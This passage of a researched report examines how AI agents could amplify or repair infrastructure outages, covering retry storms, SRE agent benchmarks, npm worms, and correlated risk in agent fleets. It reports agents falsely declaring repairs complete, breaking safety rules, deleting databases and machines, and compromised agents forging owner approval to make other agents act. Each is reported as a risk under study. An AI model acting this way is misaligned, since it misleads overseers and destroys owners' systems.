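The table follows from the general rule that a system always recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below *C*/*w*, where *C* is the normal capacity and *w* is the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load. In the example *w* is 2, so the safe limit is 500 requests a second, and a load of 700 is vulnerable. If retries have no cap, no load is safe. A vulnerable system can still recover if the trigger ends before the load reaches normal capacity, which here is 1,000/700, or about 1.43, times the normal load.

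Overload can also shrink capacity. Huang and colleagues describe a case at Twitter in which long queues filled the computers' memory. The programs then spent more time clearing memory, so they answered requests more slowly and the queues grew longer. For a system like this, *w* is the load factor multiplied by the factor for lost capacity.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that cutting the load, the standard response, treats a symptom. They simulated a server that handles 35 requests per step and receives 30, and whose callers repeat unanswered requests every four steps indefinitely. Making callers wait longer before each new attempt removed the failure but added delay. They think answering first attempts before repeats is better still. In the example above, the service would then answer all 700 new requests in time, callers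 would have no reason to send more repeats, and the overload would end without the service turning anyone away.

### How common these failures are, and whether engineers can predict them

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 metastable failures, and added the one at Twitter. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade they studied were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. A typical outage lasted between 4 and 10 hours, though one at IBM in 2021 lasted more than three days. In about 45% of cases the trigger was an engineer's error, such as a faulty configuration or code change, or an unnoticed older bug. Faulty changes were therefore a leading trigger before agents began writing so many of them.

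The study can't give a rate for ordinary faults because companies seldom publish reports on small outages. Some of the reports were also too vague to classify firmly. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, call such failures rare and say that existing protections handle the vast majority of faults in the public cloud. The two findings are compatible because metastable failures can be a tiny share of all faults and still make up a large share of the worst outages.

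Several AWS researchers co-wrote *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, which was presented five months before the October outage. The paper treats prediction as an open problem and approaches it in stages. A mathematical model covers thousands of possible settings with little computation, a simulation checks the suspicious ones, and engineers then run slow, expensive tests on real machines. In the paper's example, a server that can answer 10 requests a second receives 5, and callers wait five seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. The simulated service did not recover in the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did recover when the limit was 35. This is probably because 35 queued requests take 3.5 seconds to answer, less than the five seconds callers wait, whereas 150 take 15 seconds.

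The method is promising but still small in scale. The largest simulated chain had three dependent services, far fewer than a cloud region has. The share of retries was also 20% higher on real infrastructure than in the simulation.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a set of queues and the flow of work between them. It proves that a metastable state requires a feedback loop, meaning some quantity that depends on its own earlier value. A loop alone isn't enough, because a plain queue contains one and never gets stuck. To find metastable states, the paper's procedure runs two copies of the model on identical input, one starting empty and the other in the suspect state, and searches for a repeating cycle in which their outputs keep differing. Each added queue multiplies the number of possible states, so three queues that each hold up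 to ten items have at most 1,331 states, and ten such queues have up to about 26 billion.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoid this search with a method for proving that a design recovers from a stated set of shocks, whatever hidden fault those shocks might expose. They used it to redesign the program that manages servers at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The proof doesn't cover shocks that the designers left out. In their explanation, the underlying fault arises when one part of a system makes a sensible correction that disturbs another part, whose equally sensible correction then disturbs the first.

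### Agents that add to the load

Agents could prolong a cloud outage by trying to repair the services it affects. When a company's service starts returning errors, an agent working on it may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the company's own software or at the cloud provider. It might retry its request, restart the service or rebuild it on new machines. Any of these can be right for a local fault, but they all add work for a provider that is already overloaded.

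Retries at different levels multiply. If software sends a failed request up to three times, and the agent using it attempts the step three times, one step can produce nine requests. By the rule above, the safe load falls from a third of capacity to a ninth. The looping agent that made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend averaged about 13 a second, which is negligible to a large cloud provider. Ten thousand agents in similar loops would send more than 130,000 a second.

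Rebuilding could do more harm to the agent's owner. During the October outage, existing virtual machines kept running but new ones would not start. An agent that deleted a working machine to recreate it, as Kiro chose to do two months later, could have left its owner without a replacement for hours. Conventional automation had much the same problem. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets, replaces the machines under a customer's cluster when their credentials expire. Because new machines would not start, the replacements stalled and left clusters unusable. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's address came back.

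*When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), an opinion piece by a Cisco vice president, describes a hypothetical case in which three agents together bring down a database. One doubles its capacity, another merges machines to cut waste, and the third sends more traffic through it. The scenario is plausible, but the real incidents in the article all involved conventional automation. The article also says that each of the two systems in the DynamoDB outage worked correctly, whereas AWS calls the race condition a defect. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI to keep its services running, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues also list the risk of AI systems reacting to anomalies in ways that could amplify a problem or start a cascade.

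### Agents that repair outages

Agents might also shorten outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison, an AI system that suggests a likely cause to the engineer on duty cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Dashboards that AI assembles for each incident cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Both figures are Google's, for its own tools, and in both cases a person still makes the repair. Google's AI Operator can carry out repairs itself, but it acts alone only on minor incidents and needs a person's approval for critical operations. It has run on thousands of incidents, but the account doesn't include a success rate.

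Researchers have measured how well AI agents repair faults introduced into test systems. In an IBM Research talk, *From Chaos to Confidence*, Arora reported that AI models resolved only 13.8% of the test scenarios in early results. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, then built a team of specialised agents that repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS and two general coding agents on 90 problems in live test systems, using models from early 2026. The agents repaired 40% to 79% of the problems, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of distracting noise. The best agent repaired 83% of the problems carried over from earlier tests. A correct diagnosis helped, but agents with a wrong one still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time.

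SREGym also includes metastable failures. In one, a hotel booking application allows only 50 milliseconds for a connection and up to 30 retries, and a brief shortage of processing power sets off a retry storm. The agents reliably found the faulty setting in these problems, but none worked out how it combined with a hidden capacity limit to keep the system stuck. They sometimes fixed the system anyway by correcting the setting and restarting. In another problem, involving memory clearing like that seen at Twitter, an agent blamed a nonexistent network rule and never restarted anything.

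Newer models have a related weakness. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software on 20 repair tasks, with 3,000 attempts in all. A repair counted only if the service stayed healthy under continuing traffic for three minutes and the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time.

The agent took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of them failed. In 340 of these failures, about half, the agent mistook the end of the trigger for the end of the outage and declared success while the service was still unhealthy. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the fault had left a backlog or damaged records that the agent had not cleared. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something it had already got right. Attempts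 passed 70% of the time when the agent made no further changes after the full fix, and 53% of the time when it kept making changes.

Real outages also bring several faults at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a running system for 90 minutes and introduced about 60 faults during the first hour, with around six active at a time. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely for grouping alarms and locating causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The test is harsh because the researchers removed each fault after only 4 to 12 minutes, and they used cheaper models instead of the strongest available. On a lighter schedule of five faults, one agent handled about 17% from start to finish, compared with none on the full schedule.

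Tian and colleagues also replayed the same faults with no agent present and compared the harm to user traffic. Some agents reduced the harm by up to 23%, while others increased it by as much as 50%. The worst method did slightly better than no agent when it used a different model, so the result is weak evidence about agents in general. It does show that an agent sent to repair an outage can make it worse, at least on a test system.

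Few of these tests include people for comparison. In one that does, a database test cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. Results for diagnosis also vary widely. The best models scored 25% on finding the root cause in *ORCA-Bench*, which the vendor Traversal helped create, while the best agent in SREGym scored 73%. The scores depend heavily on how hard the problems are, and new models appear every few months, so none of these figures predicts how an agent would perform in a real outage at a cloud provider.

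The October timeline suggests that a faster repairer would be most useful before the empty record is restored. Engineers took 50 minutes to find the record and another 107 to restore it, and EC2's leases were expiring throughout. An agent that had cut those 157 minutes to 20 might have shortened the outage by far more than 137 minutes, because fewer leases would have expired and the queue would have been shorter, perhaps short enough for the lease managers to clear without help. After the record was restored at 2:25 AM, engineers had to recognise a self-sustaining overload for which AWS had no procedure, and the agents in SREGym never fully diagnosed a failure of that kind.

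## How updates and shared code spread one fault to many organisations

The AWS outage hurt companies that rented from the same provider. A fault can also hit organisations that run their own machines and have no dealings with one another, if they install the same software. A supplier may send a faulty update to all its customers at once, or a fault may enter free shared code that thousands of programs install automatically. Both have happened on a large scale without AI agents being involved.

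### A faulty file at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Besides new versions of the program, the company sends customers small files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released one of these files to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then computers around the world had crashed. Falcon includes AI models, but this file contained rules written by engineers.

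CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a list that was one item too short. Falcon's rules compare a program's activity with a set of values. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. Rules of this type could check 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepted any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July, one of the new rules required a particular value there, and Falcon read past the end of the list into invalid memory. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer.

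The file had passed several checks, none of which tested whether Falcon supplied a 21st value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st place, and so did the first rules it sent to customers, which worked. The program that inspects each file before release was written as if Falcon would supply 21 values. Microsoft certifies each new version of Falcon, but only with the files that exist at the time, so certification could not catch a fault in a later file. CrowdStrike then sent the file to everyone at once, and customers had no way to delay it. It now releases these files in stages and lets customers delay them.

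Microsoft estimated at the time that 8.5 million devices had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to large organisations that run essential services. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that machines running Linux or macOS kept working because they don't use the file.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Falcon loads early in start-up to catch malicious software that also starts early, so an affected computer usually crashed on every restart before it could fetch a corrected file. In most cases someone had to start each machine in a limited mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted they first needed its recovery key. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon back online. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that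 America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The worldwide total must have been higher, since that figure leaves out smaller firms and most foreign ones.

The CrowdStrike outage was a common shock, because no crashed computer made another one crash. An agent with permission to release updates at a similar supplier could cause the same kind of damage with one command, and the owners of the affected machines would have no say in what that agent was allowed to do.

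### Shared packages and the npm worms

The physiotherapy booking service described earlier probably contains far more borrowed code than code written by its five owners. Programmers use ready-made pieces of code, called packages, for common jobs such as handling dates. A package that a program relies on is called a dependency, and it may have dependencies of its own. Most packages for JavaScript, the main language of web pages, come from a public registry called npm.

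A project usually lists each dependency with a range of acceptable versions, such as 3.2 or anything later in version 3. When a company next builds its service, the installer fetches the newest version in that range. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, cite earlier research which found that most ranges accept new releases automatically, and they point out that a malicious release can therefore spread quickly.

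In September 2025 a self-spreading program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud began to use npm in this way. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found one that allowed publishing on npm, it could release infected versions of that developer's own packages, which then infected other developers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, which had briefly included some of CrowdStrike's. A week later *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the count at over 500. A second wave that November infected more than 800, according to an NHS Digital alert.

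A variant named ChainDrop appeared on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the account of one maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after a package, and the worm then reached more than 430 packages. The security company Aikido put the count at 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

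The two billion monthly installs are the packages' normal traffic. Infected releases were only a small part of it, so far fewer computers must have installed one. On Muncaster's figures, three packages make up about 1.7 billion of the installs, and the attackers reached all three through that first account. A worm's potential reach can therefore depend more on one person's credentials than on the number of packages it infects.

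Some of the infected releases also carried valid provenance, a signed record showing that a package came from its project's usual build process. The record was accurate because the attackers had used the real process, but a signature can't show whether the person who started the process was authorised to do so.

Microsoft advises anyone who installed an infected package to treat the computer as compromised, replace every credential stored on it and rebuild the affected software. It also found that the worm can sometimes leave a component that does damage when someone cancels a stolen credential. Cancelling the credential is the obvious first step, so a hurried response could make things worse.

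Both worms were deliberate attacks by people. An accidental fault in a popular package would reach its users through the same version ranges, but it wouldn't publish itself in other packages, so it would be a common shock rather than a cascade like the worms.

### What agents add

Agents now choose and install packages when they write code, but estimates of how often they add one differ widely. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. Using the same dataset, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent-written pull requests and classed 45% of the changes as additions, or about 0.7 per pull request. The two studies must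 be counting different things. Singla and colleagues count every changed entry in a project's dependency list, so a few pull requests that set up whole projects may account for much of their total.

Singla and colleagues also checked each chosen version against the security flaws that were public at the time. Agents picked a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people, and a safe version already existed for 87% of the agents' bad choices. The agents' changes introduced 924 flawed dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The comparison may not be fair, because they don't know whether the agents and the people worked on similar tasks. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier.

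A newer test suggests that part of the problem comes from agents relying on memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave agents 60 programming tasks without mentioning packages and ran each task three times. When the agents declared the expected package, the one using Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and the one using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. The agents never chose outdated versions when they used npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python, mostly because the usual install commands there look up the newest release. They always did with GitHub Actions, a service for building and testing code, where an agent writes the version number itself. For example, they would write version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%.

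Sharma and colleagues then added a check that rejects outdated versions and tells the agent the current one. It corrected 93% of the outdated runs with Opus 5.5 and 96% of those with DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack, and in one run it responded that the current release "doesn't exist".

Models also invent package names. An invented name usually causes an error, but an attacker who registers it can supply malicious code to anyone who follows the model's advice. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming prompts each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best commercial models of 2024 had about the same rate. Open-source models averaged 21.7% that year, while the one open model in the new test scored 4.8%.

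The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious registration could affect users of several AI companies' models. Such registrations seem to be rare so far. Churilov found that within roughly six months, someone had registered real packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the sample was too small to reveal a modest one. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

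Churilov tested models without tools, and an agent that looks up a package before installing it would catch many invented names, but not all of them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the names the models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes. Agents are also much better at spotting a suspicious name than a suspicious source. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) report that the agents they tested installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time.

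A malicious package is more dangerous on an agent's computer if it can use the agent's credentials. The agent at PocketOS found a token that could delete the production database, and malicious code running on the same machine could have found it too. Attackers have started to look for this kind of access. A malicious release of the npm package jscrambler in July 2026 collected cloud credentials and the settings files of AI coding tools, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026). Microsoft found that ChainDrop could add itself to a project's settings for Claude, so that it would start again when another developer used Claude. The worms spread well through ordinary installations, so these cases don't show that agents have already made a worm spread further.

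### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations suffered outages from 11 to 17 November 2026, and many people suspected a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), collects the explanations the organisations gave.

The first and largest outage was at Microsoft 365, whose email and office tools failed in 74 countries, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Email was down for almost 24 hours, but no messages were lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The Associated Press dates the outage to 11 November, while Microsoft dates it to 12 November.

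Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes a global Microsoft 365 outage to a hidden defect in Windows, in a configuration used only by the servers that handle email traffic. The defect arrived with a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer, and it made these servers stop responding under heavy load. The load was high because planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams chat service onto them, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have coped with all three at once. When servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, which probably added to the load on those still working. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that Microsoft's newer servers were more vulnerable than the ones in its test labs.

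Like CrowdStrike's missing value, this defect did nothing for months. A staged release would probably have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's file, because the file crashed machines as soon as it arrived, but Microsoft's fix could have passed every stage without showing a problem.

On Friday 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for four to five hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The FAA attributed it to a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot and a crash. Both explanations could be true. Three days later, officials had still not determined the original cause and were considering user error, an installation problem or a faulty router, according to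 EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' transactions on 16 November and blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems. The next day, Apple said an internal update had interrupted its App Store and music service. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, lost an internal network for classified messages during what it called scheduled routine maintenance.

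The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies said they had no evidence of either. Microsoft also said that AI and agents did not cause its outage. The stated causes support the official view, since they involve different systems and several of the faults seem to have started with the organisations' own changes. Large organisations have outages often enough for some to fall in the same week by chance, and journalists look harder for small ones after a big one. But most of these explanations come from the organisations responsible, few of which published much detail.

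AI had an indirect role in at least one outage. In October, researchers using AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching had left some systems, including some at the NSA, unable to "come back up". His account is compatible with the agency's, because installing patches is routine maintenance. On the same day, US authorities urged organisations to install an urgent fix for a bug that a start-up had used AI to find in Java, another widely used language. No similar link to AI is known for the other four outages, although Microsoft has not said what its summer network fix was for.

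### Patching slowly and patching fast

A company that delays a security fix leaves a known flaw open, and publishing the fix can help attackers find that flaw. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to study patches and work out which flaws they repair. Many companies are still slow to apply fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects took to adopt fixed versions of Java packages. Even where a project used Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates automatically, the median time was 110.6 days. Most of the delay came before anyone opened a request to make the change.

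Installing every release immediately is also risky, because a new release may be faulty or malicious and nobody has had time to notice. Several package tools therefore added a "cooldown" in 2025 and 2026, which makes them ignore a release until it is a few days old. Microsoft recommends using npm's cooldown after ChainDrop. Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns keep projects on outdated code for longer. Their own check has the opposite weakness, because it would have rejected an agent's request for the older, clean version while the registry listed an infected release as the latest.

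Suppose a company receives 200 updates a year and one in 1,000 is faulty or malicious. Other people discover nine out of ten bad updates within three days. Some updates are urgent fixes, and each day of delay in installing one carries a 1% chance of a break-in. These figures are invented, but they show how the best waiting period before installing updates depends on the number of urgent fixes.

| Policy | With 10 urgent fixes a year | With 100 urgent fixes a year |
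|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | 0.2 bad updates, no break-ins | 0.2 bad updates, no break-ins |
| Wait three days for everything | 0.02 bad updates, 0.3 break-ins | 0.02 bad updates, 3 break-ins |
| Wait three days, except for urgent fixes | 0.029 bad updates, no break-ins | 0.11 bad updates, no break-ins |

The third policy is clearly best when urgent fixes are rare. If AI finds ten times as many serious flaws, the company installs almost four times as many bad updates under that policy, because far more updates skip the wait. Testing each fix for three days first would be worse still, because it would lead to three break-ins a year. Faster testing would help reduce both bad updates and break-ins, and agents might do some of it.

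The calculation also assumes that somebody else installs new releases early enough to discover the bad ones. If every company waited the same three days, finding them would depend mostly on the security firms that scan new packages. Those firms have a good chance of recognising a worm, but they would probably miss a fault like Microsoft's, which appears only under heavy load on particular servers.

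## A mathematical model of many agents on one AI model

An update to an AI model could reach the agents of many companies at once, much as CrowdStrike's file reached its customers' computers. Reed and colleagues describe a market in which large cloud providers supply general-purpose AI that other organisations build into their products. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses the risk that arises when many agents depend on one model. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary.

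The mathematical model builds on the mathematics of bank lending. A bank with ten thousand loans can forecast its ordinary defaults quite well, because borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce. But a recession affects all the borrowers at once, and making more loans doesn't protect the bank against it.

One of their examples is a large fleet of software agents that all use the same AI model and the same tools for testing and releasing code. Each agent can change code and deploy it to production. The fault they share could be a poisoned package, or a model update that makes every agent's judgement worse at once. Engineers can reverse most of the outages the agents cause by rolling back the change, but they may not be able to reverse the deletion of a production database.

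### A shared fault does not average out

Suppose each agent's ordinary mistakes cause an average harm of *μ* per month, and in a fraction *p* of months a shared fault adds *M* to the harm each agent does. The ordinary mistakes are unrelated, so the harm they cause averages close to *μ* per agent in a large fleet. A shared fault affects every agent at once, so in those months the average rises to about *μ* + *M*, however large the fleet is.

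Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger with expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst periods. A level *τ* of 0.95 means the worst 5% of months. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

*M* × *p* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*

provided that shared faults occur in no more than 5% of months. In their example *M* is 1, *p* is 0.03 and *μ* is 0.15. Over 100 months, the average harm per agent is then 0.15 in 97 of them and 1.15 in the other three, which makes 0.18 overall. The worst five months are the three with a shared fault and two ordinary ones. Their average is (3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) / 5, or 0.75.

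Without the shared fault, a larger fleet would be much safer per agent. If ordinary mistakes vary as they do in the paper's simulation, the expected shortfall is about 0.60 for a single agent and about 0.16 per agent in a fleet of 1,000. With the shared fault, the expected shortfall per agent never falls below 0.75, so a company that expands from 1,000 agents to 10,000 faces ten times the total harm in a bad month.

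Using several models would reduce the expected shortfall. If half the fleet ran on a second model with independent faults, the shortfall would fall from 0.75 to about 0.66, and with ten equally used models it would fall to about 0.32. Real models probably fail together more often than this calculation assumes, since their developers train them on much of the same public text and code. The models that Churilov tested generated some of the same nonexistent package names. A poisoned package could also reach agents whatever model they used.

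A company can release a model update to a few agents first. If the company finds the fault while only a tenth of the fleet has the update, the shared part of the loss falls to a tenth of its original size and the expected shortfall is 0.21. A staged release would help little with a fault that goes unnoticed for months, as Microsoft's did.

Multiplying separate estimates, as with the six links of the chain, is also misleading when they share a cause. In a separate simulation of customer-service agents, Nagaraj and Lee break down an agent's expected loss into the chance of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius. Multiplying the three averages gives $838, but the true average loss is $1,775, because an attack raises all three at once. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

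### When one agent compromises the next

In the model so far, no agent affects another. But agents at the same company often share credentials and code repositories, and an attacker who takes over one agent may use these to get into others. Suppose each agent has such links to ten others on average, and a compromise spreads across each link with a probability of 20%. One compromised agent then directly compromises two others on average. This average is the branching ratio, *β*.

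If *β* is below one, the spread dies out after 1/(1 − *β*) agents on average, counting the first, however large the fleet is. If *β* is above one, the spread can reach a fixed share *S* of the fleet, which satisfies

*S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*)

The equation comes from calculating the share of agents that escape compromise. When a share *S* of the fleet is compromised, the compromise reaches an agent through *βS* links on average. If the links are random, the chance that no link carries it to a given agent is e^(−*βS*), which must equal the share that escapes, 1 − *S*.

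| Branching ratio | Spread from one compromised agent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 agents on average |
| 0.9 | 10 agents on average |
| 1.2 | About 31% of the fleet, if the spread takes hold |
| 1.6 | About 64% of the fleet, if it takes hold |
| 2.0 | About 80% of the fleet, if it takes hold |

Above the threshold, a failure may still die out by chance before it spreads far. At a branching ratio of 2, this happens about 20% of the time.

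In a fleet of 100,000 agents, a rise in the branching ratio from 0.9 to 1.2 increases the size of a failure from about ten agents to about 31,000. A new tool that gives each agent a few more shared credentials could be enough to cause that rise. A company whose fleet is just below the threshold would have seen only small incidents and might well conclude that its design was safe.

Nagaraj and Lee propose splitting the fleet into groups that share no credentials or tools. At a branching ratio of 2, two equal groups limit the damage from one compromised agent to 40% of the fleet, four groups to 20%, and sixteen to 5%. The failure still reaches about 80% of the agents in the affected group. The limit applies to each initially compromised agent separately, so an attacker who gets into every group can still compromise 80% of the whole fleet. Splitting the fleet also doesn't help against a common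 shock such as a bad model update.

Using different models may help here too, because an attack written for one model may fail against another. That lowers the chance that an attack crosses a link, which lowers the branching ratio.

### Irreversible actions and detection

Now suppose that the agents have permission to delete production databases, and count each deletion as a loss of 1. In the paper's example, an agent makes such a deletion with a probability of 1% in an ordinary month and 50% in a month with a shared fault, which again means 3% of months. For a large fleet, the expected shortfall per agent is

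0.01 + *g* × (1 − *c*) × 0.49 × 0.03/0.05

where *g* is the share of agents exposed to the shared fault, and *c* is the share of the extra danger that the company removes by taking permissions away. If every agent is exposed and keeps its permission, the result is 0.304.

| Change to the fleet | Expected shortfall per agent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.304 |
| Ten times as many agents | 0.304 |
| Better detection after a deletion | 0.304 |
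| Only half the agents exposed to the shared fault | 0.157 |
| 90% of the extra danger removed with the permissions | 0.039 |

The formula leaves a loss of 0.01 even when *c* is 1. This seems too pessimistic, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't do it in an ordinary month either.

Detection makes no difference here because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it acts only after the deletion. Their simulation also finds no benefit from detection, but it makes the same assumption, so it checks the algebra without providing evidence about real monitoring. When discussing a similar result for a single agent, they acknowledge that the conclusion depends on how a system's controls work and is not a universal law. If a reviewer saw every deletion before it ran and blocked 90% of them, the 0.304 figure would fall to about 0.03, slightly below the last row of the table. A delay before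 deletion, such as the 48 hours on Railway's website, could also give detection time to work.

The paper's policy conclusion that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk therefore holds only for actions that finish before anyone can intervene, such as deletions through Railway's older API route.

Advance review has its own weakness because reviewers can examine only so many actions. In the customer-service simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, but an attack produced many suspicious actions at once, so some went through unexamined. With review alone, about 6.6 sessions in every 10,000 still ended in an irreversible loss, or about 660 losses a year at a million sessions a year.

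Banks hold capital as a reserve to absorb losses after they happen. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, because money can cover a financial loss but cannot undo an irreversible action. A backup in a separate account comes close, but it makes a deletion reversible, so the model puts that deletion in a different category. The result therefore depends heavily on how a company sorts its agents' actions into reversible and irreversible ones before the calculation begins. PocketOS would have wrongly classed its own deletion as irreversible, because it did not know it could count on Railway's disaster copies.

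They also expect companies, left to themselves, to do too little to prevent failures. A company that takes permissions away from its agents bears all of the inconvenience, while part of the benefit goes to other companies that its failure would have spread to.

### Agents that follow one another

Agents increasingly read one another's output, so one agent's actions may depend on what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee represent this with a number *λ* between 0 and 1, the share of the other agents' average harm that an agent adds to its own. The extra harm feeds back to the rest of the fleet and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − *λ*). A *λ* of 0.6 raises the expected shortfall from 0.75 to 1.875. Imitation at a constant rate only magnifies existing harm. Without a shared fault, a very large fleet does more harm on average, but its worst months are hardly worse than its ordinary ones.

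Imitation is more troublesome when it increases under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and there is no shared fault, but *λ* rises from 0.1 in ordinary months to 0.6 in the 3% of months that are stressful. A cloud outage might have this effect if it left agents unsure of their own diagnosis. The average harm per agent is 0.167 in an ordinary month and 0.375 in a stressful one. The expected shortfall is 0.292, compared with an overall average of 0.173.

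Using different models can't close this gap of 0.119, because the agents already have no model in common. Dividing them into groups that face stress at different times narrows it slowly, to 0.023 with 16 groups, but a large cloud outage would put many of the groups under stress together. The paper calls the increase in imitation under stress a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested.

The nearest evidence comes from a trading experiment in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), which gave four AI models a task that 32 financial professionals had performed in an earlier study that Lee co-authored. Each trader sees what others have traded and gets a private signal about an asset, then chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. The signal is right 70% of the time. The AI models followed their signal in 61% of decisions in one version of the experiment and 97%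 in the other, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade whatever their signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

Hansen and Lee (2026) later presented results under the same title in which they told the agents how to make the most profitable decisions. These agents ignored their signal in 59% of decisions, mostly to follow the crowd when that was profitable. The rate of imitation seems to depend heavily on the operator's instructions, so a low rate in an uninstructed model is not very reassuring.

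Agents that don't imitate one another can still behave alike. In one version of the experiment, three of the four models followed their private signal every time, so two such agents with the same signal would make the same trade. During a cloud outage, agents at many companies would see similar error messages and might all decide to rebuild their servers without copying one another. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this kind of uniformity out of their study. The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and traders in a laboratory game face a much simpler choice than an agent managing software.

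### Agents that persuade one another

A compromised agent can also get another agent to act for it. For example, it might leave a note in a shared repository saying that the owner has approved deleting an old database, and another agent that has legitimate permission to delete the database might then do so.

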